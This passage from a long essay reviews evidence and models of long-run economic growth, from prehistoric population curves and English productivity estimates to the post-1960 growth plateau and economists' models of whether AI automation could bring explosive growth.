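Recent studies cover more places and use better statistics, but they still don't show smooth growth. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* uses 5,263 dates from the central Mediterranean. Activity there began to rise about 8,100 years ago, peaked 600 years later and then declined for about a thousand years. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* finds a marked change in the growth rate about a century after the first evidence of rice farming. *A model of long-term population growth*, by Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024), reviews the field and describes long periods of roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent, among both foragers and farmers, interrupted by declines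 that sometimes lasted centuries. Many regions had several waves of growth linked to farming instead of one.

It isn't yet clear how widespread the busts were. In *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, Roe and Hinz (2024) set out to test whether they were a normal result of early farming or depended on local conditions.

Garfinkel sees short surges followed by stagnation in these radiocarbon curves, and takes this as weak evidence against steady acceleration. Christiano points out that the surges come at different times and follow different events in each region. When he simulated continuously accelerating growth with a lot of random variation, individual runs looked similar to the curves. Garfinkel gives about a one in three chance that the curves provide almost no evidence about which account is right.

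### China's population surges

Christiano considers China's population series the only one in Garfinkel's review that could be informative on its own. China has unusually long records, though even in the 1970s, estimates of its population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent.

By McEvedy and Jones's estimates, China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, under the Song dynasty, growing about 0.35 per cent a year. That was several times the world's average rate at the time, but war and conquest later reversed much of the growth. China's population then more than doubled between 1700 and 1800. Christiano thinks the series fits continuous acceleration well if we average over long enough periods and allow for noise.

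The cause of the later surge makes it weaker evidence for Kremer's theory. Garfinkel attributes it largely to expanding trade and to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which grew on land unsuitable for rice or wheat. Historians find little sign that invention was speeding up. By one set of estimates, China's income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840, while its industrial sector shrank by half. A one-off gain in usable land can therefore make a population grow quickly for a century or two. Garfinkel allows that the spread of these crops could count as a result of technological progress, since ships had to reach the Americas.

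### When productivity began to rise in England

The best evidence close to the industrial revolution comes from English wages. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated productivity, or how much the economy produces from given amounts of land, labour and capital, for each decade from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone would be misleading, because they rose when plague made workers scarce. In the simplest version of their model,

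W = (1 − α) · A · (Z / L)^α,

where W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land and L is the number of workers. A larger α means that wages fall more steeply as the population grows. If we know W, L and α, we can work out how A changed.

The Black Death can be used to estimate α because it killed a large share of the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an α of 0.7. At that value, halving the population would raise wages by about 62 per cent without any improvement in productivity.

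England's population fell by half between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose. As the population recovered, wages fell again. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which could not have happened if productivity had grown much in between. After that, population and wages rose together.

| Period | Productivity growth per decade | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1250 to 1600 | 0% | −1 to 1% |
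| 1600 to 1800 | 2% | 1 to 4% |
| 1810 to 1860 | 5% | 3 to 8% |

Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of growth to 1600, the most likely decade in their estimates. The simple version of their model gives only a 60 per cent chance that the change came before 1640 and a 73 per cent chance that it came before 1680. The evidence for 1600 is stronger in the fuller versions. A start in 1600 would be well before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which some economists credit with starting growth by making property more secure. Possible earlier causes include printing, wider literacy, overseas trade and the end of feudalism.

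Growth accelerated after 1800 both because productivity grew faster and because land became less important to production. Food for workers and draught animals needs land to grow, as does firewood, but coal does not. Energy use in England and Wales rose more than tenfold between 1700 and 1850, almost entirely because of coal. Leaving out the falling importance of land raises the model's estimate of productivity growth after 1800 from 5 to 16 per cent a decade.

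These results fit the phase transition account, since they show no growth for 350 years and then two increases. But they don't rule out Kremer's. World population grew by about 0.6 per cent a decade between 1200 and 1500, which in his model implies productivity growth of about 0.4 per cent a decade. This is within the range for England before 1600, so even for one of the best-documented economies of the period, we can't tell whether productivity was constant or growing very slowly.

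The English data do count against the assumption in Kremer's basic model that population adjusts quickly to income. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the population would take 116 to 354 years to recover half its losses after a plague. Modest productivity growth could therefore keep incomes high for centuries before population growth caught up. This could explain prosperous periods such as those in ancient Rome and Song China without treating them as early stages of modern growth.

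### Steady acceleration or a single jump

Because the data are so poor, conclusions depend heavily on what seemed plausible beforehand. Garfinkel leans towards a phase transition because, as far as he can tell, most prominent economic historians do. Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions of the industrial revolution, while China, with perhaps 30 times as many people, produced few. Kremer's model gives no particular reason to expect this. Countries of similar size, such as North and South Korea, have also grown at very different rates, so factors other than population can hold growth back for a long time. Garfinkel also lists obstacles that premodern farming societies shared, including little organised research, few modern financial institutions and a reliance on plants for energy. England and Wales, however, already got about half of their energy from coal by 1700. Removing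 several such obstacles might have raised growth abruptly.

Christiano replies that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely, unless something made them all change together. If they changed at different times, growth would have risen gradually. Garfinkel thinks they did change within a few centuries and that some caused others. In the historian Robert Allen's account, for example, trade raised English wages, and high wages and cheap coal then made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines.

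Christiano and Garfinkel also disagree about how much randomness to allow. Christiano estimates, without having checked, that someone using Roodman's model in the year 1000 would have been uncertain about the date of the industrial revolution by 500 to 1,000 years. On that scale, Britain's lead over China is a small accident. Garfinkel would be surprised if a single equation with a noise term could describe 10,000 years of such varied growth, and suspects we may be very ignorant about it. Roodman adds that economists' idea of technology already includes institutions and culture, which might also improve faster when more people and societies are trying things out.

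Discarding the unreliable figures doesn't clearly help either side. It removes the apparent acceleration after 1 CE, but Christiano notes that it also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against his view, because growth between 1 CE and 1500 in those figures was slower than a smooth hyperbola predicts. The remaining evidence shows very slow growth before farming and clear acceleration after 1500, and he thinks a single accelerating process is the simpler explanation. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting a few hundred years would also produce gradual acceleration after 1500.

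Better output figures might not settle this. The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out that even a huge improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have shown up in total output, because most of the economy was farming. Invention could therefore have been accelerating for some time before economic growth did.

Garfinkel and Christiano reach different conclusions, but both accept that growth was far faster after the industrial revolution than before it, and that the figures for 1 to 1500 are too poor to show a trend. Garfinkel considers the two accounts about equally plausible, and Christiano does not claim that history makes it very likely that growth will accelerate again soon.

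Garfinkel thinks future growth would be hard to predict safely even if past growth had changed through phase transitions. If the growth rate has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, he would put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 per cent on that evidence alone. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky points out that growth has changed dramatically before, whether gradually or in jumps. He is responding to the argument that growth has been constant, so a forecast of dramatic change needs exceptionally strong evidence.

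A past jump doesn't guarantee another. One reader of Garfinkel's review suggested that there may be only a limited number of transformative inventions, most of them made in the last 200 years, in which case growth will eventually fall back towards zero. The two accounts also differ on when the next acceleration would come. Christiano expects the wait to be a small multiple of the current doubling time, which for today's world economy means decades. If growth instead jumps when particular obstacles disappear, two jumps roughly 10,000 years apart are almost no guide to when the next will come.

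## Why growth stopped accelerating after about 1960

Forecasts of explosive growth extrapolate an acceleration that ended, for the world as a whole, around 1960. Scott Alexander's blog post *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) charts the world economy's doubling time, which falls for thousands of years, apparently heading for zero, and then levels off.

### How the chart works

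The vertical axis shows how long the world economy took to double from a given year, and the horizontal axis shows how many years before 2020 that was. Both are logarithmic. If growth is hyperbolic with end date S, the time to double from year t is

(1 − 2^(−b)) · (S − t).

When S is 2020, the doubling time is a fixed fraction of the number on the horizontal axis, so the dots form a straight line. A hyperbola with a later end date flattens near the right-hand edge, even though growth keeps accelerating. If b is 1 and S is 2100, the doubling time falls from 70 years in 1960 to 45 in 2010, but it would have to fall to about 12 to stay on a straight line.

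Counting back from 2020 also stretches recent decades on the graph. The 50 years from 1960 to 2010 are as wide as the 300 years before 1960. If Alexander had counted back from 2100, those 50 years would be only as wide as the 78 years before 1960, and the plateau would look much shorter.

Alexander says that 2020 was an arbitrary choice and that the pattern is similar with the logarithm of output on the horizontal axis. AI Impacts drew a graph of that kind and found that the acceleration had reversed over the previous 50 years. The choice of axis can't explain this, because the doubling times themselves stopped falling, and on a hyperbola they always fall, whatever the end date. In Roodman's series, output grew fast enough between 1950 and 1970 to double in about 15 years, but since then it has grown at a rate that doubles it in about 20.

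### World growth and frontier growth

The table splits world output growth into population growth and growth in output per person, using Roodman's series and standard population estimates.

| Period | World output, growth a year | Population | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 1950–1970 | 4.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| 1970–1990 | 3.4% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
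| 1990–2019 | 3.4% | 1.2% | 2.2% |

Output growth has been fairly steady since 1970 because output per person grew faster as population growth slowed. Much of that faster growth came from poorer countries catching up. World output growth averaged a little over 5 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s and about 4 per cent in the 1970s. The economist Jim O'Neill (2020) puts it at 3.3 per cent in the 1980s and 1990s and about 3.5 per cent in the next two decades, and attributes the increase almost entirely to China.

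Growth has been slower in the 2020s. The World Bank (2026) reports growth of 2.9 per cent in 2025 and forecasts 2.5 per cent for 2026 and 2.8 per cent for 2027. The 2026 figure partly reflects war in the Middle East and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, so it is weak evidence about the long run. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2025) projected average growth of 2.5 per cent for the 2020s up to 2027. These figures are lower than the IMF's because the IMF's main measure gives more weight to poorer, faster-growing countries.

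Growth in output per person in the richest economies, or frontier growth, is a better guide to invention, because those economies can't grow by copying others. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, whose equation for ideas Kremer adopted, shows that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2.0 per cent a year since around 1880.

So growth at the frontier stopped accelerating long before 1960. Alexander also thinks Britain left its hyperbolic path by about 1900. World growth kept accelerating for another half-century as medicine, sanitation and existing technology spread to more countries, and it peaked during the recovery from the Second World War. The year 1960 therefore marks the end of that spurt more than a change in the pace of invention.

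### Whether computing counts as a transition

Modis and Panov both list computing as a milestone, but it doesn't yet count as a transition if a transition has to raise the growth rate permanently. According to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), output per hour of work in the United States grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by only 1.6 per cent a year since. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and antibiotics don't count either, since they all arrived or spread during the century and a half of 2 per cent growth that Jones describes.

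The economist Chad Syverson (2026) writes that past general purpose technologies, those with uses throughout the economy, did make productivity grow faster. This is compatible with Jones's figures if the accelerations were temporary. The economist Robert Gordon, for example, regards the fast growth in American productivity from 1996 to 2004 as a blip.

Official statistics may undercount the benefits of computing, such as free search engines and better phones, which could explain the missing effect. But the undercount would have to be enormous. If true frontier growth had risen from 2 to 3 per cent a year in 1970, income per person in 2026 would be about 1.75 times the official figure. Statisticians would also have to be missing more than they did in the past, when they probably undercounted the benefits of electric light and antibiotics.

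Slow adoption is a more plausible explanation, but it doesn't fully fit the timing. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, and electricity took about 50 years to transform factories and cities. The microprocessor dates from about 1970, so a similar delay would have put the main effect of computing around 2020, but growth then was slower than in the 1990s.

Computing is also a small part of the economy. In Jones's data, information technology's share of American business output stayed between about 3 and 4.5 per cent from 1985 to 2025, because prices fell about as fast as use grew. He attributes computing's limited effect to "weak links", because most work needs several tasks done well and the slowest or least reliable one holds back the rest. A faulty rubber seal, for example, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of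 AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his example that a desktop computer with about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s does not make its owner 100 million times more productive.

A small share of output doesn't by itself explain why growth stopped accelerating. If a sector with 4 per cent of output improved by 35 per cent a year, as chip density has, it would add about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth, which is most of the 2 per cent. Either products made with chips improved far more slowly than the chips, as the weak-links account implies, or growth elsewhere slowed enough to hide the gain.

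Jones also suggests that great inventions may have kept growth from slowing. On that view, computing mattered, but its gains replaced those that electricity and engines were no longer providing.

### How much more research each advance takes

There is good evidence that growth now takes more effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published in its final form in 2020, divided the growth of productivity by the number of researchers behind it:

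research productivity = growth rate of technology / effective number of researchers.

The estimated number of researchers is American spending on research and other intellectual property divided by the pay of highly educated workers. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, this measure of research effort rose 23-fold, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. The rise in effort accounts for a factor of 23 in that fall, and slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of a little under 2.

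Bloom and colleagues also looked at particular technologies, in case economy-wide totals were hiding steady progress in each field.

| Area | Fall in research productivity a year |
|---|---|
| American economy as a whole | 5.1% |
| Computer chip density | 6.8% |
| Crop yields | about 5% |
| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | about 5% |
| Individual firms, on average | about 10% |

By the 2010s, doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the whole economy, research effort has to double about every 13 years just to keep growth constant.

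These results depend on counting each idea as a percentage improvement. If researchers improved crops by the same number of bushels every year, this definition would show their productivity falling, because each gain would be a smaller percentage of a larger harvest. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. Percentages are the right measure for explaining why growth stopped accelerating.

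We can use their result to estimate φ in Kremer's general model, where a lower φ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. In that model, research productivity falls at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of technology. If technology improved by 2 per cent a year, 1 − φ is 5.1 / 2, or about 2.5, and φ is about −1.5. If it improved by 1.5 per cent, φ is −2.4. Growth in the model stops accelerating once φ falls to −2, even if better technology still produces more people. So the increasing difficulty of finding ideas may have badly weakened the old feedback loop, but this calculation can't show whether it would have stopped it.

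A newer study, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), disputes that ideas have become harder to find. It found that American firms now get more patents for a given amount of research. Firms whose patents grow faster still have faster productivity growth, and that link has been fairly steady, but the growth that patents don't explain has declined. The data cover more than four decades and all non-farm businesses with employees, according to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*.

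This seriously challenges the idea that researchers are running out of discoveries, and Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell instead. But patents are a poor measure of knowledge, since firms can file more of them on smaller advances. The two accounts also disagree about the cause, but in both, a large increase in research has failed to speed up growth.

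### Three ways to read the plateau

The plateau could be permanent. In *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018), the retired physicist Ron Nielsen argues that world output left its hyperbolic path around 1950 and population followed around 1963. Output now follows a slower exponential curve, while population growth keeps slowing. Modis's S-curve also implies a slowdown, though he puts the turning point much later.

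If ideas keep getting harder to find and the number of researchers stops growing, growth won't even stay at 2 per cent. Let g be the growth rate of technology. With constant research effort,

dg/dt = −(1 − φ) · g², so 1/g rises by 1 − φ every year.

This is Roodman's equation for explosive growth with the sign reversed. If growth (g) starts at 2 per cent a year, 1/g starts at 50. With 1 − φ at 2.5, 1/g reaches 100 after 20 years and 300 after a century, so growth falls to 1 per cent and then to a third of a per cent. Technology would only double in that century, whereas steady growth of 2 per cent would increase it sevenfold.

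Another reading is that the plateau is a pause. *Where I have landed on ideas getting harder to find* describes slower growth as a historical aberration, because people's ability to find ideas has usually improved faster than ideas have become harder to find. There have been long pauses before. From 1 to 1000 CE, world output grew at only about a quarter of the rate Roodman's equation implies, but growth later accelerated again. This reading implies that growth will speed up again, but not when.

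The present pause is much larger than that one if we measure it by growth instead of years. World output rose by about half between 1 and 1000 CE, but it has risen more than tenfold since 1960. With Roodman's exponent of 0.55, a tenfold rise should have made growth about three and a half times as fast, but growth has slowed instead. This counts heavily against the view that the slowdown is a pause in a hyperbolic trend. It is less of a problem for Hanson's growth modes, since the farming mode lasted seven or eight doublings at a roughly constant rate. If growth does come in modes, a faster one could still follow, as *A note on historical economic growth* suggests.

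Alexander prefers a third explanation, that the feedback loop broke because output no longer produces more people. After the demographic transition, extra output went into machines instead, and, as he puts it, "tractors can't invent things". If so, growth will stay flat or slow down unless something other than people can turn output into new ideas, which he suggests AI could do.

The timing doesn't fit his date of 1960 very well. World population was still growing at close to its peak rate in 1970, according to FRED's *Population Growth for World*. Children also take decades to become inventors, so falling birth rates can't have caused the economic slowdown of the 1970s. The explanation works better for the countries that did most of the research, where family size began to fall during the nineteenth century and growth has been steady since about 1880.

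Those countries then partly replaced population growth by moving a larger share of their people into research. American research effort could grow by 4.3 per cent a year, several times as fast as the population, because researchers started as such a small share of it. That share can't rise forever. The broken loop therefore seems the best explanation for the end of the acceleration. Ideas also became harder to find, which is probably why so many extra researchers only kept growth steady. AI Impacts also expects a "profound slowdown" if past acceleration depended on population, unless machines can replace human labour.

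### Karnofsky's argument that 2 per cent can't last

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, argues that steady growth is itself a strange thing to expect. He starts with growth of 2 per cent a year, his estimate for the frontier, which doubles an economy about every 35 years. After 8,200 years the economy would have grown by a factor of

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70.

He then estimates the number of atoms in the galaxy, since nobody could get beyond it in 8,200 years without travelling faster than light. The highest estimate he found for the galaxy's mass is 4.5 × 10^12 times that of the Sun, or about 9 × 10^42 kilograms. Dividing this by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, gives at most 5.4 × 10^69 atoms. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's. At 3 per cent growth, the economy would reach the same point in about 5,500 years.

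Energy use would reach its limits sooner. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* calculates that continued growth in energy use would require the output of the whole galaxy within 2,500 years. In a little over 400 years, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water.

Karnofsky concludes that growth must eventually fade, collapse, or accelerate until it reaches its limits. If growth accelerated, it would reach those limits much sooner. An economy that doubled every year could do so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month could do so for at most about 20 years.

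Many readers objected that economic value need not depend on the amount of matter. A better song or medicine can be worth more without using more atoms. Karnofsky agrees that this is possible in principle, and in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* (August 2021) he tries to show how far it would have to go. He imagines a year in which every second is worth as much to one person as everything the world now produces in a year. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year, 2 per cent growth would still use up the gain in about 9,150 years. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this brings the date forward by only about 115 years.)

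That is a good reason to doubt that growth could stay steady for another 10,000 years, though Karnofsky says he never meant it as a proof. It doesn't show that an explosion is near. Growth could continue at 2 per cent for another thousand years and multiply the economy by only about 400 million, far less than the number of atoms in the galaxy.

Karnofsky considers stagnation less likely than an explosion because his chart of economic history shows growth "accelerating dramatically". But most of that acceleration came before 1960, and anyone who extends the trend needs a reason to think that whatever drove it will return. Growth could also fade without any crisis. If the rate started at 2 per cent and halved every century, the economy would level off at about 17 times its present size.

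## Whether AI would restart the acceleration

If growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer produced extra people, it might accelerate again once output could produce AI that works and invents. Tom Davidson (2021) argues that this could happen in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether economics gave good reasons to dismiss forecasts of world-changing AI this century. He defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the current rate, and concludes that it is plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

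### Turning output into workers

Davidson imagines Google announcing a robot that can do any task a person can, for less money. Firms would spend part of their income on more robots, which would raise output and pay for still more robots. Some of the robots would do research. This would restore Kremer's feedback loop, with AI systems in place of the extra people.

To see what this does to growth, we can separate the things output can build from the things it can't. The following version simplifies one of the models in Davidson's appendix:

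Y = A · M^x · F^(1−x),

where Y is output, A is technology, M is everything that investment can increase, and F is everything in fixed supply. The exponent x measures how much production depends on M. Today M is machines and buildings, F is people and land, and x is about 0.4, which is capital's share of income. If AI systems could do every job, labour would move from F to M. Only land and other natural resources would be left in F, and x might rise to 0.9.

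Suppose that research uses the same mix of inputs, and that φ again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Leaving out constants,

dA/dt = A^φ · M^x · F^(1−x).

Let a be the growth rate of technology and m the growth rate of M, and suppose that society invests a constant share of output in M. The research equation implies that a rises only if x · m is greater than (1 − φ) · a. The production function implies that m rises only if a is greater than (1 − x) · m. Both can be true at once only if

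x / (1 − x) > 1 − φ.

This is the condition for super-exponential growth. Davidson takes φ to be about −2, based on Bloom and colleagues' data, so the right-hand side is 3 and growth accelerates only if x is above 0.75. With x at 0.4, the left-hand side is 0.67 and growth does not accelerate. With x at 0.9, the left-hand side is 9, well above 3, and growth accelerates.

The AI loop would have a wider margin than the old one did. With φ near −2, Kremer's loop works only if land's share of output is below about a third, Kremer's own high estimate of that share. With x at 0.9, φ could fall almost to −8 before growth stopped accelerating.

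For φ = −2, the model settles into a path on which

dm/dt = (x − 0.75) · m², and output grows at (x + 0.25) · m.

This has the same form as Roodman's equation. The table compares growth with and without AI workers. M initially grows by 3 per cent a year in the first two cases, and by 20 per cent in the last because AI workers are so cheap.

| Years from the start | Output growth without AI workers (x = 0.4) | With AI workers, slow start (x = 0.9) | With AI workers, fast start (x = 0.9) |
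|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 23% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 3.6% | 33% |
| 25 | 1.5% | 3.9% | 92% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 4.5% | infinite after 33 years |
| 100 | 1.0% | 6.3% | |

Without AI workers, growth slows because the number of people is constant and ideas keep getting harder to find. If the stock of AI workers grows slowly at first, growth accelerates from the first year but takes almost two centuries to reach 30 per cent. Explosive growth this century therefore requires both meeting the condition and a stock of AI workers that grows quickly from the beginning. How quickly it grows depends on what AI workers cost.

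### The cost of an AI worker

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated how cheap AI workers would have to be. They wrote the review at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In one of their models technology never improves, and growth comes only from building more machines and AI workers. Output then grows by more than 30 per cent a year if

cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) · $150,000,

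where s is the share of output that society saves and invests.

They based the cost on an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. A dollar's worth of AI hardware could do about 2 × 10^18 a year, so hardware to match a brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, explosive growth requires saving about 20 per cent of output, which is within the range of saving rates in Western countries.

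The result depends on the cost per worker. Society would have to save about 32 per cent at $30,000 and about 46 per cent at $50,000. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain and leaves out robot bodies, which many jobs would need. On the other hand, it holds hardware prices constant, although they have been falling for decades.

AI might also change how much people save. *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which AI takes over tasks from workers, so more income goes to owners of capital, who save more of it. Their savings help pay for further AI investment. But in the model, this investment continues only while investors expect it to continue, so a loss of confidence could stop the accumulation of AI workers even if the technology worked.

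### Separating AI research from the rest of the economy

Davidson's 2021 models mostly treat technology as a single quantity. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead models a network of sectors in which research in one can make research in others more productive. Better chips, for example, let software researchers run more experiments. In a second feedback, higher economic output pays for more research and more computers. Growth becomes explosive in the paper's sense (super-exponential) if the two feedbacks together are stronger than diminishing returns to ideas.

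In a column about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they explain that the condition needs only three kinds of data: labour's share of the economy, how steeply returns to research diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI has automated. They took the returns to research from Bloom and colleagues and from a 2024 study of progress in AI algorithms. The main results are:

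| Automation | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| 8% of tasks in every sector | long-run growth rate doubles |
| 13% of tasks in every sector | growth becomes super-exponential |
| All software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere | output reaches infinity within six years |

The 13 per cent threshold is far below the one in Davidson's earlier model. In that model, x had to rise from 0.4 to 0.75. Full automation would raise it to 0.9, so AI would have had to take over about 70 per cent of labour's share.

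The difference probably comes mainly from chips and software, where a given amount of progress raises the difficulty of finding new ideas much less than in the whole economy. For the whole economy, 1 − φ is about 3. The figures in Davidson's 2021 report imply only 0.2 for computer hardware and 0.15 for machine-learning software. Bloom and colleagues' chip data imply the same value for hardware, since research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year while chip density rose by about 35 per cent, and 6.8 / 35 is about 0.2. In the 2026 model, automating a task in hardware research therefore does several times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in final goods production.

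The 13 per cent figure also depends on how tasks combine. Like the production function above, the model lets large amounts of one input make up for a shortage of another. If AI took over tasks worth 13 per cent of output, a thousand times as much AI work would multiply output by 1,000^0.13, or about 2.5. A million times as much would multiply it by 6, and output could keep rising without limit as AI work increased. If the economy instead needed every task in fixed proportions, automating those tasks would raise output by at most 15 per cent, because the gain would come only from people moving to the remaining 87 per cent of the work.

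Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and think bottlenecks are important, but they reply that AI can overcome them if it automates new tasks fast enough. However, the six-year simulation leaves out bottlenecks, and they say an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to explode. They describe their results as showing what is possible and give no probability in the column.

Other economists expect much less. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2 per cent in total to American output over ten years, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). Potlogea and Ho helped to build *GATE* (2025), a model in which investment in computing drives automation, and the extra output pays for more computing. Growth surged more easily in this model than they had expected. Much of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI will be able to do, which none of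 these growth models can determine.

### What the long record adds

The case for explosive growth does not depend on data from before 1900. Many of the models that economists designed to explain the steady growth of the twentieth century produce very fast growth once machines can replace workers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews many such models.

In some of them AI doesn't even have to speed up research. If machines improve at a fixed rate g, and the number of people and the amount of land stay constant, long-run output growth is

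[x / (1 − x)] · g.

Raising x from 0.4 to 0.9 multiplies the growth rate by more than 13. Davidson cites a 2001 model by Hanson in which computers improve at the pace of Moore's law and eventually do all the work. Growth in the model rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year. That is explosive by Davidson's definition, but it is still exponential because the rate settles at its new level.

Garfinkel's doubts about ancient population figures therefore don't affect this part of the argument. But nobody has tested the modern models in an economy where output could produce workers, because rich countries left that situation before good data began. The only period when the full feedback loop may have operated has the worst data, though Kremer's comparison of isolated regions is some evidence that the loop was real.

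The record also matters to someone who distrusts all the models, a position Davidson calls the ignorance story. In Roodman's data, growth first passed 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. Anyone who ruled out a tenfold increase at either of the earlier dates because nothing like it had happened before would have been wrong. If we don't know why growth rose in the past, or why it has been steady since, we can't be confident that it won't rise again.

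This argument is a good reply to anyone who dismisses 30 per cent growth only because it is unprecedented. But it is a weak reason to expect such growth, because the same ignorance is also consistent with stagnation. It also relies on very few past increases in the growth rate, and only the latest is well documented.

The record is even less useful for predicting a date. Roodman's date of 2047 comes from a model that implies the economy is already growing by about 7 per cent a year. Davidson built an alternative that starts from actual recent growth. Each time world output grows by 60 per cent, the model multiplies the growth rate by a ratio drawn at random from past changes, with more weight on recent ones. This moved the median date for 30 per cent growth from 2043 to 2093. The model gives a 10 per cent chance of such growth by 2036 and a 15 per cent chance that it never happens. Davidson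 doesn't take the exact numbers seriously, and the model still assumes that the old pattern continues, with or without AI.

As of June 2021, Davidson thought there was a more than 30 per cent chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time for explosive growth by 2100, and a more than one in three chance that it would then cause such growth. Multiplying these gives his conclusion that explosive growth by 2100 has a more than 10 per cent chance. Elsewhere in the report he puts the overall chance at about 30 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu read this higher figure as conditional on advanced AI, but he doesn't state it that way. They themselves considered the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century "about even", and warned against placing much confidence in that estimate.

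Economists gave far lower numbers in a 2018 survey that Davidson cites. Their average forecast for growth in output per person up to 2100 was 2.1 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. The survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and didn't mention AI, so it is poor evidence of what they thought AI could do.

### Work that AI can't do

Machines have been taking over work for more than a century without making growth accelerate. Davidson's explanation is that the work left to people limits output. If machines make bread and cheese almost instantly but people still assemble the sandwiches, the number of sandwiches depends on how fast people assemble them. Farming, for example, became so productive that it is now a small share of rich economies, and further improvements to it barely affect total growth.

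This is the weak-links problem that Jones uses to explain the limited effect of computers, and it is the most serious objection to explosive growth. A 2026 paper by Jones and the economist Christopher Tonetti applies it to AI. As Davidson and colleagues describe the argument, the tasks that only people can do limit output, so each additional AI worker adds less than the last and the growth caused by AI trails off.

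Bottlenecks rule out endless acceleration, but they may allow a burst of explosive growth. Suppose the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. If AI does 90 per cent of the work at almost no cost and everyone moves to the remaining 10 per cent, output can rise at most tenfold. If output grows by 30 per cent a year, it reaches that limit in less than nine years. If the same automation takes 50 years, it adds only about 4.7 per cent a year. Whether growth is explosive therefore depends as much on the speed of automation as on its eventual extent. Retraining workers would also take time, so the real increase would be slower than in this example.

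Some jobs, such as carer, athlete and priest, may not be automated because customers want a person to do them. Davidson doubts that this preference alone would prevent explosive growth. It would do so only if nearly all spending eventually went to human services, including spending by governments and companies that compete for resources and military power. Any group willing to use machines for everything could also outgrow the rest.

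A different bottleneck appears if AI automates research but not production. With x at 0.9 in research and people still essential for making goods, growth accelerates only if

0.9 > 1 − φ.

The whole economy fails this test by a wide margin, because 1 − φ is about 3. Computer hardware and AI software pass it easily. AI could therefore improve itself faster and faster for a time without world economic growth also accelerating. Davidson argues that much better AI would soon find ways to automate production as well. That is plausible, but it is an extra assumption needed to get from a forecast about AI research to one about world output.

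### Whether the result depends on exact numbers

Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), accepts that AI could speed up growth dramatically but finds it hard to imagine sustained growth of 30 per cent a year. He argues that the models used by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu produce explosive growth too easily and are extremely sensitive to one number. In the simplest of these models, output is proportional to the capital stock raised to some power. If the power is exactly 1, growth is steady. If it is slightly lower, growth fades, and if it is slightly higher, output reaches infinity in a finite time.

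This criticism is stronger against models of steady growth, which need the exact value, because acceleration needs only a value above some threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu find that with Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how hard ideas are to find, the power can be as low as 0.68. Growth would then still accelerate even if inputs that nobody can increase accounted for almost a third of production.

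Hammond also doubts that the estimate would hold with vastly more researchers. He expects the return on extra research to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. The models already include ideas getting harder to find at the rate seen in the twentieth century, so his objection holds only if the difficulty rises faster than that. This could happen, since an economy with billions of AI researchers would be far outside the range of the data. With x at 0.9, however, 1 − φ would have to triple from about 3 to 9 to prevent acceleration.

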